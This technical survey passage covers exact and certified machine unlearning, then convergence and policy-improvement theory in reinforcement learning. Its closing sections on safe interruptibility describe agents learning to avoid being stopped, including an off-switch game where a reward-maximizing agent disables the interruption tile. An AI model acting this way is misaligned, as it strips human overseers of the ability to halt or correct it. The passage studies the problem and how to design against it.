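$$\theta = \Big(I+\sum_i \varphi_i\varphi_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\sum_i y_i\,\varphi_i .$$

The two items from the coupling example have features $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$ and targets of 1 and 0. The weights fitted to both are about $(0.405,-0.143)$. Subtracting the second item's terms from both sums and solving again gives weights of $(0.5,0)$, exactly the same as training on the first item alone. The coupling of 0.8 doesn't prevent exact removal because the terms in the sums don't depend on the weights.

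Each step of gradient descent adds up gradients at the current weights, which depend on all the earlier steps. For such learners, Cao and Yang propose removing the deleted example from the training data and resuming training from the old model. If the loss has a single minimum, training ends there from any starting point, so the deletion is exact.

When the training loss has several minima, Cao and Yang count unlearning as complete if retraining without the deleted example could have produced the same model. This is weaker than requiring the unlearned model to follow the same distribution as a retrained one. Suppose that random starting points lead equally often to two minima without the example, but nearly always lead to the second with it. Resuming training from the old model after the deletion will then usually end at the second minimum, so the result is still evidence that the example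 was used.

### Certified removal in linear models

Logistic regression has a convex loss but no formula in terms of fixed sums. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, approximate the retrained weights with one step of Newton's method:

$$w^{-} = w^{*} + H^{-1}\Delta .$$

Here $w^*$ are the trained weights, $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data, and $\Delta$ is the gradient that the deleted example contributed. In the regression example, $H$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and $\Delta$ is about $(0.190, 0.143)$. The step adds $(0.095, 0.143)$ to the weights, which gives $(0.5, 0)$. The step is exact for squared loss because the Hessian doesn't depend on the weights.

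For logistic regression, the Hessian changes with the parameters, so the step ends slightly away from the retrained model, where the gradient on the remaining data would be zero. If all inputs have length at most 1, Guo and colleagues prove that the norm of this gradient after the step is at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularization. With a million examples and $\lambda=0.01$, this bound is about 0.01. Bounds computed from the actual data are several orders of magnitude smaller.

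A small error can still give the deletion away. In a table whose rows start at zero, a leftover value of 0.001 shows that somebody once supplied data for that row. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the training loss, so that the weights vary from run to run by enough to mask the error. The resulting guarantee is called certified removal. For every set $S$ of models, it requires

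$$e^{-\epsilon} \;\le\; \frac{P\big(U(A(D),\,D,\,z)\in S\big)}{P\big(A(D\setminus\{z\})\in S\big)} \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}.$$

Exact unlearning is the case $\epsilon=0$. At $\epsilon=1$, an outcome that has a 1% chance under retraining has at most a 2.7% chance after removal. A relaxed version also allows a small probability $\delta$ that the bound fails.

The errors add up over successive removals, so the developer keeps a running total of the error bounds. With $\epsilon=1$, $\delta=0.0001$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the developer must retrain once the total passes about $\sigma/4.4$. More noise allows more removals but makes the model less accurate.

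On LSUN, a set of a million photographs of scenes, allowing more than 10,000 removals before retraining reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds to retrain. Unusual examples are harder to remove because they move the weights more.

These savings apply only to the last layer. The features came from a network trained on a billion other images, which the guarantee does not cover. Guo and colleagues can cover features learned from private data by training the feature network with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the distribution of the trained model. In a test on house numbers with $\epsilon\approx0.1$, combining this feature network with a last layer that supports removal reached 71.2% accuracy, while a network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7%.

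Linear models with very many parameters may need a second Newton step. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that the distance from the retrained weights shrinks as $p^{-0.5}$ after one step and as $p^{-1.5}$ after two, where $p$ is the number of parameters. With 100 times as many parameters, the distance is 10 times smaller after one step and 1,000 times smaller after two.

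### Why a deep network has no such shortcut

Subtracting the change an example made to a shared weight may not remove the example's influence, because that change also affects later training steps. For example, a model might have one weight, which starts at 0 and is its prediction for every example. Each training step moves the weight halfway to the current example's target. Example A has a target of 1 and moves the weight to 0.5. Example B has a target of 3 and then moves it to 1.75. If the developer now subtracts the 0.5 that A added, the weight is 1.25, whereas training on B alone would have given 1.5. The step on B was smaller because A had already moved the weight towards B's target.

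If A and B had separate rows in a table, the subtraction would work. For this one weight, a developer could still calculate the correction by hand. In a deep network, an early example slightly changes the gradients of millions of later steps, and no formula reduces those changes to a few sums. The Newton step doesn't solve this, because its guarantee requires a convex loss and a deep network's loss isn't convex.

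Path dependence also means that there is no single set of weights to aim for. Many practical unlearning methods for language models are local, meaning that they use only gradients on the data to be forgotten. The simplest is gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on those data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* analyzes two linear models that learn from the same datasets in opposite orders and then undergo the same gradient ascent. In every direction that the forgotten data cover, each step multiplies the difference between the models by a factor greater than one. At a factor of 1.1, fifty steps make the difference 117 times as large, so the two models cannot both end near the same retrained model.

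The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters in the same four stages, placing the stage that taught refusals first, second, third or last. They then tried to make each model unlearn the refusals. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the average log-probability of a refusal by 7.9 when that stage came first and by 0.18 when it came last. The damage to mathematical ability also differed by over 20 percentage points between orders.

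This result still allows exact unlearning. A developer who knows the order of the training stages can define the target as the model produced by the same stages in the same order without the deleted example. But a method that uses only the current weights and the data to forget cannot determine which target applies. All exact methods for deep networks use the remaining data or plan for deletion before training starts, so the theorem does not cover them.

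### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known method of this kind, called SISA for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". It has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into shards, with each example in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Feed in the shard's data slice by slice, and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' predictions, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.
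4. To delete an example, find its shard, load the last checkpoint from before its slice, and retrain that one model without the example.

Neither the other models nor the checkpoint was trained on the example, so the retrained ensemble has the distribution that the definition requires. Examples share parameters only within a shard, so SISA amounts to a table with one row per shard. The rule for combining predictions must not be learned from the training data, or the developer would have to retrain it too.

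With 20 shards, deleting one example requires retraining on a twentieth of the data. Slicing reduces that retraining by at most a third on average, because retraining has to repeat every slice from the affected one onwards. The original experiments used 50 slices per shard, which with 20 shards requires storing up to 1,000 checkpoints.

Deletions that arrive together are likely to fall in different shards. If $K$ random deletions arrive and there are $S$ shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is

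$$1-\Big(1-\frac1S\Big)^{K}.$$

With 20 shards, ten deletions affect about 40% of the shards and 100 deletions affect over 99%. Sharding therefore saves less retraining when the developer handles more requests at once. The table shows how much retraining 100 deletions require, measured in complete training runs and ignoring slicing.

| Deletions per batch | Ordinary retraining | SISA with 20 shards |
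|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

With 20 shards, a developer who has to act on each deletion request immediately avoids 95% of the retraining, but one who can wait for 100 requests gains almost nothing from sharding. Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that requests affect about one data point in a million. That is one deletion in a dataset of a million examples, but about 1,000 in a dataset of a billion, enough to touch all 20 shards if the developer handles them together.

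If some people are more likely to ask for deletion, the developer can put their data in a few small shards so that deletions rarely affect the other shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this may make the model less fair, since members of groups that a system treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw.

### What sharding costs in accuracy

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, so it has less to generalize from. On two simple tasks, predicting shopping behavior and reading house numbers, splitting the data into 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Retraining was 4.6 times faster for eight deletions on the shopping task and 2.5 times faster for 18 deletions on the house-number task.

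On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster. ImageNet has about 1,280 images per category, so with 20 shards each model was trained on only about 64 images per category.

Starting from a pretrained network recovers much of the accuracy lost to sharding. When a network pretrained on ImageNet was trained further on a smaller image collection split into ten shards, the gap was about four percentage points in top-1 accuracy and less than one in top-5 accuracy. But the developer can then unlearn only the data used in the later training, because every shard's model starts from the pretrained weights.

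Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, adapted SISA to delete a whole category of images, such as all dogs. Random sharding doesn't help with this because every shard would contain dogs, so they assigned each category to one shard and one slice. Their best version also had a gating network, which selects the shard model to classify each image. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, for two shards of three slices each.

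| | One network | Sharded, no gating | Sharded, with gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before deletion (%) | 81.67 | 66.19 | 73.12 |
| Accuracy after deletion (%) | 75.78 | 61.39 | 70.12 |
| Initial training (seconds) | 78 | 58 | 96 |
| Retraining (seconds) | 70 | 17 | 17 |

The accuracy after deletion is measured partly on images of the deleted category, which the model can no longer label correctly, so part of that drop is intended. The gating network recovers nearly half of the accuracy lost to sharding, but it also undermines the guarantee, because it was trained on images of every category and Mahi and colleagues do not retrain it after a deletion. They argue that it stores only which shard an image belongs to, but its weights depend on the deleted images. Judging by the initial training times, retraining it would add up to 38 seconds, raising the total from 17 seconds to about 55,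 compared with 70 for the single network.

The absence of any "dog" predictions shows only that the model no longer uses that label, though they present it as confirmation of exact unlearning. Images of dogs may still have affected how the network recognizes cats.

For language models, the computation needed to generate text is a further obstacle. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) notes that with $n$ shards, every answer requires running $n$ models. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider SISA rarely practical for modern language models because of the storage and special training pipeline it needs.

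Preference training makes deletion harder still. Suppose a developer trains 20 reward models on separate shards of the comparisons and then trains a policy on their average score. To delete one comparison, the developer has to retrain only one reward model, but the policy learned from all 20, so the developer also has to repeat its training in full. DPO avoids the second stage, but sharding it would produce 20 policies.

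A developer can also put the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, so that a language model learns from them in context. Deleting an example then means leaving it out of future prompts. This is exact if the example did not influence which other examples the developer chose, or if the developer repeats that choice without it. Including the examples makes the prompt for every question longer.

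### Modules that a developer can switch off

Retraining even one shard takes time, during which the system is either offline or still using the data to be removed. S³T, introduced in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024), avoids this wait by using LoRA's small added matrices. It first trains the matrices in the last layer on slice 1, then freezes them and trains those in the layer below on slices 1 and 2, and so on. The matrices for slice 3 therefore depend on the first three slices but not on any later ones.

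If someone deletes an example from slice 3, the developer switches off the matrices for slice 3 and every later slice. The developer doesn't have to retrain anything, and stores one model instead of SISA's series of checkpoints. But a deletion from slice 1 disables all the matrices, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues train several copies on different orders of the slices. With three slices, they might use the orders 1-2-3, 3-1-2 and 2-3-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the third copy still has the matrices it trained on slices 2 and 3.

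A model with $L$ slices provably needs at most $L$ orders for the best possible resistance to deletions. Training $L$ copies still multiplies the initial training compute by $L$, and only the fine-tuning data can be deleted.

Switching off a module completely removes the deleted example's influence, but it also removes the influence of the other examples in the affected slices until the developer retrains. The resulting model therefore differs from one retrained on all the remaining data.

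The same trade-off arises with FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. Each owner of a private dataset trains an expert module alongside a frozen public model, without sharing the data. The developer then combines the experts into one network, in which a router weights each expert's contribution to each token. If an owner withdraws, the developer leaves out that owner's expert. This removes the whole dataset's influence exactly, because the other experts never trained on it, provided that nobody has tuned the router or the combined model on it. Removing a single document would still require retraining that owner's expert. Each new owner also adds parameters to store, and any copy of a withdrawn document in the public data can still influence the model.

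Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides a network by subject instead of by owner. The developer labels the training data that they may later want to remove, such as texts about dangerous biology, and lets the gradients from those texts update only a chosen part of the network. After training, the developer deletes that part. Selective gradient masking, a refinement from 2025, reserves parameters for the labeled subject during pretraining and sets them to zero at the end.

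These methods localize influence but do not remove it exactly. In the example with targets of 1 and 3, suppose the prediction is the sum of two weights, and routing lets A change only the second weight and B only the first. Training on A moves the second weight to 0.5. The error on B is then 2.5 instead of 3, so training on B moves the first weight to 1.25. Deleting the second weight leaves a prediction of 1.25, the same wrong answer that subtraction gave. Training on B alone would have given 1.5. Blocking A's gradient kept A from changing the first weight directly, but A still changed the error used to update that weight.

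The deletion would be exact only if the developer switched off the second weight while training on B. The two parts would then be as isolated as SISA's shards and could no longer learn to work together. Gradient routing gives up exactness so that they can. Its main drawback is labeling, because the developer has to decide before training what may later need to be removed, and the rest of the network can learn from any text the labels miss. Gradient routing is therefore better suited to removing a dangerous capability than to fulfilling an individual's deletion request.

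### Replaying the training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps ordinary training on a single network and makes it repeatable. For every small batch of data, the system logs which examples the batch contained, the random seed, the learning rate and the position in the training run. It also saves checkpoints. To delete an example, the developer loads the last checkpoint saved before the example was first used and reruns training from there. A dummy text with zero weight takes the deleted example's place, so everything else stays in the same position.

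Replay addresses path dependence by fixing the training path. Its target is the original run with the deleted examples' places left empty, and it can match that run bit for bit. When a random 5% of the training examples were deleted from a Pythia language model, all 2,775,208,960 parameters were identical to those from a separate run of the same target. The optimizer state was also identical, which matters if training later continues. A Llama model with a billion parameters gave the same result when 400 of 4,000 examples were deleted.

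The match holds only for the declared target. When Abdullah X instead packed the remaining examples into new batches without gaps, a smaller Pythia model ended with different weights in all four tests. Either target is valid, so a developer who promises exact deletion has to say which one they mean. The two runs that matched also shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have gone unnoticed. All the tests used a single GPU, and large-scale training across many GPUs is harder to reproduce exactly.

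Replay saves little computation unless the deleted data appeared late in training. If $m$ deleted examples lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the first of them lies on average a fraction $1/(m+1)$ of the way through. Even with a checkpoint right before it, the developer has to repeat a fraction

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

of the training. That is 50% for one deletion and 95% for 20. With several passes, every example already appears in the first one, so a single deletion from a five-pass run means repeating about 90%. In the Pythia test, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original training 3,183.

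The log for that model took up only 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. But the developer has to record it from the beginning of training, and cannot reconstruct it later for a model trained in the usual way. The log also keeps the identifiers of deleted examples, which may themselves be sensitive.

### What deletion leaves behind

Because exact methods require so much computation, most work on language models uses approximate ones, whose effects can often be reversed. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue that a test of forgetting should also measure how easily the model recovers what it lost. They used several methods to make an image classifier unlearn one category, then looked for small changes to the weights that would restore its accuracy on that category. The model unlearned by fine-tuning behaved much like one retrained without the category. Models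 unlearned by gradient ascent or by an update based on estimated influence did not, although their accuracy had suggested successful forgetting. The images in that category had been altered to make them hard to learn from, so the specific results may not apply to ordinary data.

Exact unlearning leaves no hidden influence of the deleted example in the model, so an attacker who tries to restore the example has no advantage over one who starts from a model that was never trained on it.

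However, a model that never used an example may still give the right answer. In the regression example, deleting the second item changes its predicted score from 0.24 to 0.4, whereas a table would return it to 0. The 0.4 comes entirely from the first item, whose features overlap with those of the second. Similarly, a language model may infer someone's employer from other documents after the developer has exactly unlearned that person's file. To remove a dangerous capability, a developer would have to delete all the training data that supports it, and exact unlearning does not identify that data.

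Exact deletion may have little effect on a model's behavior. In the Llama test, the 400 deleted examples were questions and answers about fictitious authors. The model's scores on those questions had nearly the same distribution before and after the deletion. Abdullah X draws no conclusion about forgetting from this, partly because it is unclear how much the model had learned from those examples.

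Deleting an example's influence from one model also does not remove it from other systems that learned from that model. Cao and Yang call the chain of results derived from a piece of data its lineage, and argue that a system should forget the whole chain. For AI developers, that chain can include a policy trained with an old reward model, or a new model trained on text that an old one generated.

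Finally, deletion can expose the data it removes. If the table's prediction changes from 7/10 to 6/9, anyone who saw both values and knows the counts can tell that the deleted outcome was positive. Shared parameters can reveal more. Someone who knows $H$ and has the regression weights from before and after the deletion can multiply the difference between them by $H$. The result, $(0.190, 0.143)$, points in the same direction as the deleted item's features, $(0.8, 0.6)$.

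Cao and Yang describe a related attack by Calandrino and colleagues, who compared a website's recommendations before and after a user bought a book. They inferred six purchases per user, with 90% accuracy, for over a million users of LibraryThing. The recommendations changed because of new purchases rather than deletions, but comparing a model's outputs before and after a deletion could reveal the deleted data in the same way.

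Exact replay makes such comparisons easier because both versions share the same seeds and data order, so any difference between them comes from the deletion. The noise in certified removal also offers little protection, because the developer draws it once, before training, and it largely cancels when someone subtracts one version from the other. Deleting many examples in one batch helps, since an observer then sees only their combined effect. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the two versions together, but it lowers accuracy more than most developers would readily accept.

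## Reinforcement learning: convergence, policy improvement and safe interruption

In reinforcement learning, unlike in most of the cases so far, the learner's choices determine which data it sees. Some methods also use the learner's own estimates as training targets. An error that spreads through shared parameters can therefore affect later training data or targets, and grow.

At each step, the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of rewards from $s$ onwards, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is less than 1. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

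### When value estimates converge

Q-learning estimates the values of the best possible policy. After each step it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the target. It contains the agent's own estimate for the next state, a practice known as bootstrapping.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* lists the standard conditions under which a table of Q-values converges to the correct values. There must be finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the rewards must be bounded. The learning rates $\alpha$ must sum to infinity, but the sum of their squares must be finite. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often.

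The proof repeatedly bounds the largest error in the table. If no entry is wrong by more than $E$, the average target for any entry is wrong by at most $\gamma E$, because the discount shrinks the error in the next state's value. Each update moves one entry towards such a target and doesn't change the others. Once the agent has updated every entry often enough, the largest error is close to $\gamma E$ or below, and the same argument applies to this smaller bound.

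With shared parameters, an update that improves the value estimate for one state can make the estimate for another worse. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in the 1990s that this can cause the estimates to diverge. A version of their example has only two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. A linear model with a single weight $w$ gives the states the values $w$ and $2w$, so it can represent the true values exactly, at $w=0$.

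Suppose each round of training computes the targets from the current weight and then fits both states equally well by least squares. Both targets are $2\gamma w$, and the new weight is

$$w_{\mathrm{new}}=\arg\min_v\,\big[(v-2\gamma w)^2+(2v-2\gamma w)^2\big]=\tfrac{6}{5}\,\gamma\, w .$$

The weight grows whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6. At $\gamma=0.95$, it grows by 14% per round.

| Round | Table, state 1 | Table, state 2 | Shared weight, state 1 | Shared weight, state 2 |
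|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 3.71 | 7.41 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 700 | 1,400 |

In the first round, the table's estimate for state 1 also gets worse, but the largest error falls from 2 to 1.9. In the linear model, raising the estimate for state 1 raises the estimate for state 2 by twice as much, and that estimate is the next round's target.

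A real agent following this chain wouldn't see the two states equally often. It would spend nearly all its time in state 2, where updates shrink the weight. The weight shrinks overall if fewer than about 18% of the updates come from state 1. More generally, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that the estimates converge when a linear model learns the value of the policy that generates its data. The theorem doesn't cover Q-learning because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it learns about the best policy while following another. Divergence requires the combination of shared parameters, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook calls the deadly triad.

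Deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games, use all three. They compute targets from an old copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. This usually helps, but the least-squares example diverges even though it also holds its targets fixed during each round. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues reported in 2018 that the values learned by such networks often became unrealistically large but rarely grew without limit, so this kind of divergence is possible but uncommon.

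### Gradient methods for value learning

Ordinary value learning diverges in the example because it does not follow the gradient of any fixed loss. It treats the target as a constant, although the target moves with the weights. Gradient temporal-difference methods, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2008 and 2009, correct for this movement. Let $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ be the features of the current and next states, and let $\delta=r+\gamma\, w\cdot\varphi'-w\cdot\varphi$ be the gap between the target and the estimate. One version keeps a second list of weights $u$, which learns to predict $\delta$ from the features:

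$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\big[\delta\varphi-\gamma\varphi'(\varphi\cdot u)\big],\qquad u\leftarrow u+\beta\,(\delta-\varphi\cdot u)\,\varphi .$$

In the two-state example with equal data, the ordinary term $\delta\varphi$ averages $0.35w$, which pushes the weight away from zero. The best value of $u$ is $0.14w$, which makes the correction average $0.399w$. Subtracting it leaves $-0.049w$, so the weight shrinks and the estimates converge to the truth.

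These methods converge slowly. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $u$ kept at its best value, halving the error takes about 141 updates, compared with 34 for ordinary learning on data from state 2 alone. The method also doubles the number of weights and adds a second learning rate to tune. If the data come from another policy, each update needs a correction for how likely the two policies were to choose the action, which adds noise. The guarantee covers a linear model that evaluates one fixed policy. For neural networks, the corresponding theorem guarantees only a local solution.

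### Improving every state at once

Much of the reinforcement learning for language models adjusts the policy directly. The basic guarantee here is the policy improvement theorem. If a new policy chooses an action with $Q^\pi(s,a)\ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state, then it is at least as good as $\pi$ from every starting state. This is because following the new policy for one step and $\pi$ afterwards cannot lower the value. The same is true at the next state, so repeating the argument shows that following the new policy at every step cannot lower the value either.

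A table can always make such a change because it can pick the action for each state separately. With shared parameters, an improvement in one state may come with a worse choice in another. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better an action is than following $\pi$, and the exact change in value from a starting state $s_0$ is

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\,A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

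Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in each state. A developer who has only run the old policy does not know these shares.

Suppose an agent starts in state 1 and can "stay" or "go". Going earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, both actions lead back to state 1, but going earns −3. Staying earns 0 in either state. The old policy always stays, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. With a tabular policy, one step of policy improvement produces the best policy, which goes in state 1 and stays in state 2. Its value from state 1 is 5.26.

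Now suppose the policy has one parameter for both states, the probability $p$ of going. The old policy never visits state 2, so its data come only from state 1, where going has an advantage of 1.

| $p$ | Gain predicted from the old policy's states | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.17 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | −1.21 |
| 1.00 | 10.00 | −8.95 |

The best shared policy gains only 0.80, and a large step makes the agent much worse. Small steps are safe because they hardly change which states the agent visits.

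Sham Kakade and John Langford turned this observation into a guarantee in 2002. Their conservative policy iteration follows a candidate policy with probability $\alpha$ at each step and the old policy otherwise. Let $\bar A$ be the candidate's average advantage over the states the old policy visits, and $\varepsilon$ the largest absolute value of its average advantage in any one state. In a slightly simplified form, their bound is

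$$\text{gain}\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha\bar A}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the example, the candidate always goes, so $\alpha=p$, $\bar A=1$ and $\varepsilon=3$. The bound becomes $10p-540p^2$. It guarantees an improvement only for $p$ below 0.019, and the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.046 in one step. The best step is about 18 times as large as the one that maximizes the bound. Using the bound also requires knowing $\varepsilon$, which here comes from a state the old policy never visits.

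Mixing policies restores the guarantee partly because the mixture does not have to fit into one network. The developer has to store every earlier policy, so storage use grows with each iteration. Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, keeps one network and limits its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy. The guarantee in its theorem depends on the largest divergence in any state, but the practical algorithm limits only the average over visited states and takes larger steps than the theorem allows.

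Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers have often used for RLHF, is further from the theory. It stops rewarding a change in an action's probability once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This clipping does not enforce the limit in a network, because training on other states changes shared parameters and can push the probability further, which could not happen in a table. PPO often works well in practice, but the improvement theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

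### How far policy gradients get

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that gradient methods do not get stuck at a poor policy when a table gives each state its own action probabilities, the gradients are exact, and the starting states cover those the best policy visits. In this setting, a policy that no small change improves is nearly optimal, even though the value is not a concave function of the policy.

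The number of steps depends on the method. In the table below, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\epsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in value, and $D$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of the time the best policy spends in a state to the chance that training starts there. Only the last row includes constant factors.

| Method for a tabular policy | Steps needed |
|---|---|
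| Gradient ascent on the probabilities | $D^2SA\,/\,(1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2$ |
| Gradient ascent on softmax scores | Converges, but with no bound on the time |
| The same, with a penalty on near-zero probabilities | $D^2S^2A^2\,/\,(1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2$ |
| Natural policy gradient | $2\,/\,(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon$ |

The plain softmax method can converge very slowly because its gradient almost vanishes when a policy puts nearly all its probability on a bad action. The natural policy gradient rescales the update to avoid this. For a tabular policy, it multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its advantage, however rarely the agent visits the state. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it needs at most 2,000 steps, regardless of the number of states.

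For a policy with shared parameters, the shortfall after $T$ steps of the natural policy gradient is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}+D\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}.$$

More steps remove the last term, and more data remove $\epsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}$, the error from finite samples. The factor $\kappa$ measures how well the data cover the feature directions. $\epsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}$ is the lowest mean squared error the features allow when fitting the values. It is zero for a table and for a linear model that can express every policy's values. Otherwise it remains, and $D$ multiplies it because the agent may end up in states where the fit is worse than average.

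With $\gamma=0.9$, $D=10$ and a typical error of 0.01, so that $\epsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}=0.0001$, the remaining term is 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values cannot exceed 10, so even a fit this close may lose a tenth of the maximum possible value. The bound still improves on older ones for approximate value methods, which depend on the error in the single worst state. Agarwal and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised learning can control average error but usually cannot guarantee a small error in the worst state.

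In the two-state example with one shared $p$, starting only in state 1 makes $D$ infinite, because the best policy spends 47% of its discounted time in state 2. Starting equally often in both states reduces $D$ to 1.05. The approximation error remains, because with a shared $p$ the policy still can't go in one state and stay in the other.

### Learning despite interruptions

People may need to stop an agent while it is still learning. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The average reward for fetching a box falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

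They model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior. In state $s$, the agent follows an interruption policy with probability $\theta_t I(s)$, where $I(s)$ describes when people want to interrupt and $\theta_t$ rises towards 1. Otherwise it follows its usual policy. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and interruption policy, some sequence $\theta_t$ rising towards 1 lets the usual policy converge to the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted again.

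An agent that maximizes reward given the interruptions can fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, with $\gamma=0.5$, the best uninterrupted behavior has a value of 2 but passes through a state where interruptions occur. If the agent is interrupted there at least half the time, the value of this behavior falls to 1.75 or less. Avoiding the state has a value of 1.8, so the agent avoids it and is never interrupted.

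Tabular Q-learning is safely interruptible. Its target uses the best next action, not the one the agent actually took, so an interruption changes which entries the agent updates but not the values those entries converge to. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, is not safely interruptible, because its target uses the actual next action and it therefore learns the value of being interrupted. It can be made safely interruptible, with almost no downside, by drawing the next action in the target from the agent's usual policy even when an interruption overrides that policy.

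Both guarantees require the agent to keep exploring despite the interruptions. One schedule that works is to explore with probability $1/\sqrt n$ on the $n$th visit to a state and set $\theta=1-1/\sqrt n$. With two actions and a person who always wants to interrupt in that state, the agent tries a given action by exploration with probability at least $1/(2n)$. The sum of these lower bounds diverges, as the proof requires, but it is only about 5 after 10,000 visits and 7 after a million. The guarantees apply only in the limit, so an agent could still behave badly for a very long time.

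The proof relies on separate values twice, once for the convergence of Q-learning and once for the fact that a table's final values don't depend on how often the agent visits each state, as long as it never stops visiting them. With shared parameters, the final values can depend on visit frequency, much as DPO's minimum depends on sampling frequency.

Suppose fetching a box is worth 1 on half the days, when the boxes are in yard A, and 0.4 on the other days, when they are in yard B. Sorting is worth 0.6. A model with a single parameter for fetching learns the average, 0.7, so the robot goes out. If people override three in four trips to yard A, only a fifth of the remaining data comes from there. The average falls to 0.52, and the robot stays inside every day. The robot learned to avoid going out because of the interruptions, even though each target was correct and the learner was off-policy.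 A table with a separate entry for each yard would keep the values 1 and 0.4.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the guarantee, which holds only as a long-run average, for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. The guarantee therefore does not strictly require a table, but that agent is uncomputable. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be made safely interruptible. These methods include policy gradients, the usual choice for language models.

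### Tests with an off-switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents safe interruption as a small game within a suite and tests two neural agents, A2C, which learns a policy, and Rainbow, an extension of deep Q-networks. Neither agent solved the whole suite satisfactorily. The suite also covers quite different problems, such as side effects and absent supervisors, so this overall result is weak evidence about interruption in particular.

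In the version of the off-switch game in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42, but crosses a tile that freezes the agent half the time. A 12-step route that detours to a button disabling the tile scores 38. A frozen agent never reaches the goal, so the direct route averages at most 21, and an agent that maximizes reward presses the button. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the intended behavior in the same game as indifference to the interruption.

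The theorem applies only when the learner treats the interruption as its own action. Tabular Q-learning would also press the button if it treated freezing as part of the environment's behavior. An agent's failure in this game is therefore not evidence that shared parameters broke the guarantee.

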